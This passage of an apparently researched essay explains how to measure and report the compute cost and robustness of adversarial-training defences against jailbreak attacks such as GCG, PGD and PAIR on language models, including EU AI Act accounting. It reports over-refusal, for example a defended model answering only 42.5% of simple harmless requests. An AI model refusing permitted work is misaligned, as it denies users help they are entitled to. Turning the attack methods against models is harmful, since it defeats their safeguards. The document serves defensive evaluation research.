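However, a fixed test has a serious weakness because developers can tune their defences to pass it. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work in which Milad Nasr and colleagues designed attacks around 12 recent defences and broke them over 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that automatic attacks on language models are still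 less effective than skilled human attackers, so a low ASR may only mean that the attack was poor. It treats computational effort as part of the threat model, the statement of what an attacker knows and can do.

Researchers can deal with this by fixing the effort instead of the procedure. Each defence would first face the same standard attack at the same budget, which makes the comparison repeatable. It would then face an attack adapted to it, to test whether the low ASR was real, with compute and working time kept equal across defences. Schwinn and colleagues also describe a simple check from earlier work on images, that an attack should do better with a larger budget. If the ASR stays flat or falls when the number of steps doubles, the attack may have a fault, and any compute-to-target figure based on it would be unreliable.

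### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Howe and colleagues used a threshold of 2%, Canale used 10%, and Ehghaghi and colleagues used 50%. None of these thresholds is derived from how much harm a successful attack would do. Rankings can reverse between thresholds, as in the invented example, so a team could pick the one that makes its own method look best.

Testing nearby thresholds partly addresses the problem of choosing one. Canale registered two alternatives in advance and got exponents of 0.58 for a 5% target and 0.47 for 20%, close enough to 0.60 that the conclusion didn't depend on the choice. Ehghaghi and colleagues say users can change their measure's 50% threshold to suit their own case.

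It is better to publish the whole curve. A reader with a 3% requirement can then find the compute for 3%, and anyone can see where the curves for two methods cross. Readers should choose the threshold themselves, because a spam filter and a model that could help with weapons don't need the same one. The objection still applies to any single number in a paper's abstract, even one that summarises the curve. Ehghaghi and colleagues also report a figure based on the area under each curve, but that area depends on the compute at which the curve stops, which is as much a choice as a threshold is.

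Each point on a curve of ASR against training compute needs a full set of test attacks, and running them can take more compute than the training being evaluated. The lowest part of the curve matters most for dangerous requests and is also the hardest to measure. With 500 test examples, an ASR of 2% means ten successes, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. With 40 requests, the number *MixAT* uses, even zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of almost 9%.

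Checkpoints from a single long run can also give a misleading curve. In the 60-round runs of Howe and colleagues, a model at round five had trained only against GCG attacks of about 8 to 13 steps. A run planned for five rounds would have reached 64 steps by then, using more compute and probably producing a more robust model, so its point on the curve could be far from the long run's. To find out what a small budget can achieve, a team has to run some complete training schedules at that budget, and the curve should show which points come from complete runs.

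## What to include in the total and how to report it

Every point on a cost-robustness curve depends on what its compute figure includes. A developer who wants to apply CAT needs to know how much compute one good model takes, while someone funding research on defences needs the total for the whole project, including everything that didn't work. These totals can differ by a factor of thousands.

### Using a defence and inventing one

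| Work | Part of using the defence | Part of inventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | All model updates, including those on utility data | – |
| Attack generation | All attacks made for the final run, including discarded ones | Attacks made for earlier designs |
| Attacker training | Training that each new defended model requires | Training an attacker that later users can download |
| Hyperparameter trials | Trials that each new model requires | Trials that settled the published defaults |
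| Failed runs | Restarts that users should expect | Abandoned designs |
| Evaluation | Choosing a checkpoint and testing the finished model | Comparisons with other defences and tests of each component |

Hyperparameter trials are the hardest to assign. *MixAT* trained ten models with different shares of rewritten requests, which would take about 80 A100-hours at the default run's speed. A developer who accepts the default share doesn't have to repeat those runs, so they belong in the compute total for inventing the method.

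But published settings don't always work for other developers. When the same team retrained LAT on Llama-3-8B with the official code, at least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of requests, compared with 40% for the LAT model that its developers had released. On Zephyr-7B, the team's LAT models quickly became less useful as they became more robust, which made tuning difficult. A developer adopting LAT for a new model will probably need several runs, and the compute for all of them is part of the total.

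Failed runs also divide into those that later users can avoid and those they should expect. Xhonneux and colleagues tried another loss for the harmful text and couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful, so later users can avoid that loss. But if a quarter of runs with the final method collapse, users will need an average of 1.33 runs for each success, and the paper should report this.

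### From 0.7 GPU-hours to 1,904

Xhonneux and colleagues report that their experiments took at least 1,904 GPU-hours in total. A single run of CAT, the method they developed, makes 780 updates at 3.2 seconds each, which is 0.7 GPU-hours. The project therefore used about 2,700 times as much GPU time as one CAT run.

The 3.2-second figure may be too low for a typical run. *MixAT* reports that retraining CAT on Zephyr-7B took 13.3 A100-hours, about 19 times the run time estimated from that figure. Even at 13.3 A100-hours per run, the project used over 140 times as much GPU time as one run.

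Training the seven defended models in the main results accounts for little of the 1,904 GPU-hour total. Their 4,152 updates would take 3.7 GPU-hours at 3.2 seconds each, or 73 at the speed in *MixAT*, which is at most 4% of the total. Testing took more. The main results include GCG attacks on 13 models with 40 requests each, which would take about 173 GPU-hours at 20 minutes per request. The rest presumably went to other attacks, usefulness tests, controls, tuning and abandoned designs, but the paper gives no breakdown. Readers also can't convert the total into FLOPs, because it combines hours on V100s, an older GPU, with hours on two versions of the A100.

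*MixAT* estimates that evaluating each model with GCG on 240 requests would take six days on one A100. That is 144 GPU-hours, 18 times as many as training the MixAT model takes on A100s. The paper therefore uses GCG on only 40 requests and runs attacks that need less compute on the full set.

Suppose a developer tries three settings of MixAT, a quarter of all runs fail, and the developer tests each finished model with GCG on 40 requests. Getting three finished models takes four runs on average, or 32 A100-hours if failed runs last as long as successful ones. The tests take another 72 A100-hours, based on the 36 minutes per request implied by the six-day estimate. The total is 104 A100-hours, 13 times the 8 hours for a single run. The 8-hour figure is therefore much too low for planning, but it is still the right one for comparing MixAT with CAT because both need the same tests.

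### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. In the version that Xhonneux and colleagues completed, authors state whether they have described the computing resources for each experiment well enough for others to reproduce it. According to the accompanying guidance, they should report the type of hardware, its memory, the compute for each run and an estimated total. They should also disclose whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs.

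Xhonneux and colleagues answered "Yes" on the checklist and pointed to their total GPU-hours. Readers can work out the training time of one run from details elsewhere in the paper, but not the time for evaluation or tuning. The checklist therefore led to a published project total, but not the breakdown its guidance describes. It also has no separate question about the compute used for the search, because it covers every kind of experiment.

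ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences on language processing, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, uses a separate form for compute and offers awards for completing it. The top award requires logs from the training runs. Authors who can't or don't want to share their figures can submit the form with an explanation instead. Accepted reasons include lack of time, company secrecy and competition.

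### How the European Union counts training compute

The EU's AI Act imposes additional duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and presumes that a model poses one if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOPs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on estimating training compute. Under these guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but for models without systemic risk, they should count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".

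The European Commission lists several kinds of compute to include or leave out. Most of them have a counterpart in adversarial training:

| Compute | Commission's cumulative total | Defence compute |
|---|---|---|
| Model updates | Included | Included |
| Generating training data that isn't public, including discarded data | Included (forward passes) | Included |
| Generating data that is public | Left out | Left out for users who download it |
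| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | Left out | Included for an attacker that each defended model needs |
| Evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Left out | Left out and reported separately |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Left out | Left out of FLOPs, but included in GPU-hours |
| Attacks inside the training loop | No explicit rule | Included |

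The annex doesn't mention adversarial training. The closest rule is about synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the total includes the compute for generating all 100. GCG similarly tests hundreds of suffixes and keeps one, so the rule arguably covers its forward passes. The same reasoning applies to prompts from an attacker model.

PGD on embeddings fits the rule less well because it produces no text and half of its operations are in backward passes, while the rule mentions only forward passes. A developer might also argue that refusing harmful requests isn't a capability, or that an attack is a form of red-teaming. The second argument is weak because the exclusion covers only purely diagnostic work, and the inner loop produces the inputs for training. The safest course is probably to include the search and say so, since the Commission expects developers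 to document their assumptions.

For most fine-tuning defences, the choice of what to include in the total won't change a model's legal status. A company that modifies someone else's model may become its legal provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to a summary in Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. For an eight-billion-parameter model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, a third is about $2.4\times10^{23}$ FLOPs, roughly 100,000 times as much as the adapter run in the next table.

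Whether the search for adversarial examples counts toward the total could matter if a developer attacked every example throughout pretraining. With ten PGD steps, a model whose ordinary training takes $2\times10^{24}$ FLOPs would need about $1.5\times10^{25}$ including the search, and it would be above the Act's threshold only if the search counts.

### A reporting table, filled in

This table describes an invented run that trains an adapter on a chatbot. The pass counts and FLOPs follow from the settings, while the GPU time, memory and test results are placeholders for measured values.

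| What to report | Entry for the invented run |
|---|---|
| Model size | 8 billion parameters, all active for every token |
| Tokens per pass | 512, for attacked and utility examples alike |
| Trained weights | An adapter with 40 million parameters; all other weights frozen in a 16-bit format |
| Model updates | 1,000 |
| Batch composition | 64 examples: 8 attacked, 56 utility |
| Attack steps | 10 PGD steps per attacked example, starting afresh each time |
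| Candidates per attack step | None |
| Forward passes | 64,000 for updates and 80,000 for attacks |
| Backward passes | 64,000 for updates and 80,000 for attacks (input gradients only) |
| FLOPs for updates | $1.05\times10^{18}$ |
| FLOPs for search | $1.31\times10^{18}$ |
| Baseline | No-attack control, $1.05\times10^{18}$ FLOPs; overhead ratio 2.25 |
| GPU time and hardware | 2.2 GPU-hours on one H100 |
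| Peak memory | 46 GB |
| Tuning trials | 5 earlier runs, 11 GPU-hours in total; one collapsed |
| Attack success rate | 8% (16 of 200 requests; 95% interval 5% to 13%), compared with 60% for the control |
| Test attack | GCG, 500 steps, 512 candidates per step, run separately against each model |
| Usefulness | General-knowledge score 61% before and 60% after; harmless requests answered 98% before and 95% after |
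| Evaluation compute | About $8.2\times10^{19}$ FLOPs for the GCG test of the defended model |

A reader can check the compute from the other rows. With an adapter, an update on one example takes about $4NT$ operations, and so does an attack step:

$$\text{updates: } 1{,}000\cdot 64\cdot 4NT = 256{,}000\,NT \approx 1.05\times10^{18}$$

$$\text{search: } 1{,}000\cdot 8\cdot 10\cdot 4NT = 320{,}000\,NT \approx 1.31\times10^{18}$$

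The total is $2.36\times10^{18}$ FLOPs. The search accounts for 56% of this, even though the program attacks only one example in eight. The GPU time provides another check. An H100 at peak speed would need 0.66 hours for this many operations, so the reported 2.2 hours implies 30% utilisation. If the table gave half an hour, which is less than the time needed at peak speed, either the time or the operation count would be wrong.

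One approximation in the Commission's annex counts six operations per parameter for each training token. This leaves out the attack search and gives $1.57\times10^{18}$ FLOPs here. If the search counts toward the total, the true figure is 50% higher. The Commission accepts an error of only up to 30% of the reported estimate.

The overhead ratio would fall from 2.25 to 1.18 if the attacked requests were 64 tokens long instead of 512, so the table should list attacked and utility examples separately when their lengths differ.

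Assuming GCG processes 100 tokens per candidate, evaluation takes about 35 times as many operations as the whole training run, so it needs its own row. Adding it to the defence compute would hide almost any difference between two training methods and make a team that tested its model thoroughly look wasteful.

The interval in the table reflects only the number of test requests. It doesn't include variation from an attack's random choices, which can matter more. *MixAT* reports three runs of PAIR against the same CAT model with the same 40 requests, with success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. The 95% interval for the first result is about 29% to 58%, which excludes both of the others. A team that can run each attack only once should say so beside the interval.

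Usefulness can vary as much between training runs. Three MixAT models trained with different random seeds answered 63%, 74% and 88% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set of questions that an overcautious model might refuse. The table should include scores from a test of this kind as well as from a knowledge test. In experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues, R2D2 scored 61.7% on a general-knowledge test, slightly above the undefended Zephyr model, but answered only 42.5% of simple requests such as "Tell me a story".

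### Two vague claims, rewritten

"Our defence is ten times cheaper than adversarial training" leaves out the unit, the baseline and the resulting robustness. For the invented run, a version that readers could check might be:

> On the same eight-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 updates and the same data, our defence used $2.36\times10^{18}$ FLOPs including search. A baseline version with five GCG steps and 64 candidates per step used $2.27\times10^{19}$, or 9.6 times as many. The runs took 2.2 and 14 H100-hours, respectively. A 500-step GCG attack succeeded on 16 of 200 requests against our model and 12 of 200 against the baseline.

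Readers can now see that the saving in GPU time is 6.4-fold, not tenfold, and that the two models are about equally robust, within the precision of a 200-request test. Readers who know that R2D2 uses 512 candidates can also see that this baseline runs a much lighter search.

"Negligible overhead" could be true or false of the same run, depending on the comparison. A clearer version would be:

> The attacks added $1.31\times10^{18}$ FLOPs to fine-tuning, an increase of 125% over the no-attack control. The added compute is about 0.0002% of pretraining compute. We merged the adapter into the model afterwards, so answering a request takes no additional compute.

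The pretraining figure assumes 15 trillion tokens, as before. A lab that has just pretrained the model would reasonably call the overhead negligible, but a university group that only fine-tunes would need more than twice its usual compute.

A published claim can be this specific and still be short. In one sentence of their abstract, He and colleagues give the unit (FLOPs per training step), the baseline (standard LAT with full fine-tuning) and the drawback ("a moderate cost in robustness"). The only vague word is "moderate", which they could replace with a measured success rate.

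### Is it worth the trouble?

An author who keeps the necessary records could probably fill in most of the table in an hour. The settings are already in the program's configuration, the pass counts and FLOPs can be calculated from them, and standard software records running time and peak memory. Calculating the interval for the attack success rate takes one line of code and no further experiments.

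Repeating runs is a much greater burden. Xhonneux and colleagues answered "No" to the checklist's question about error bars because several runs would have taken too much compute, especially for evaluation. Requiring three seeds for every result would favour large laboratories and might lead smaller teams to test against weaker attacks. It seems more reasonable to ask for repeated runs only for the main result and to let authors state that they ran everything else once.

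It can also be hard to reconstruct the compute of a whole project, since failed runs often leave poor records and several projects may share a cluster. A rough figure is enough here. The Commission's 30% margin would be a sensible standard, given that the two accounts of R2D2's settings give totals that differ by a factor of sixteen.

Companies that don't want to reveal a model's size or how long they trained it can still publish the overhead ratio, the batch composition, the attack settings and the search's share of the total, none of which reveals the model's size. Outsiders could then judge how much compute the same defence would add to training their own model, though they couldn't check the absolute total.

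Reporting the full cost mainly helps later researchers, who would otherwise have to reconstruct the missing numbers or rerun the method. The cost table in *MixAT* has a question mark for R2D2's memory use, and one line in R2D2's model card could have prevented the dispute over its settings.

Conferences could require any paper that claims to reduce compute to report its settings, FLOPs, GPU time and baseline. They could also ask for a rough project total but make it optional. Papers that make no efficiency claim could report only their settings, since readers can calculate most of the rest.
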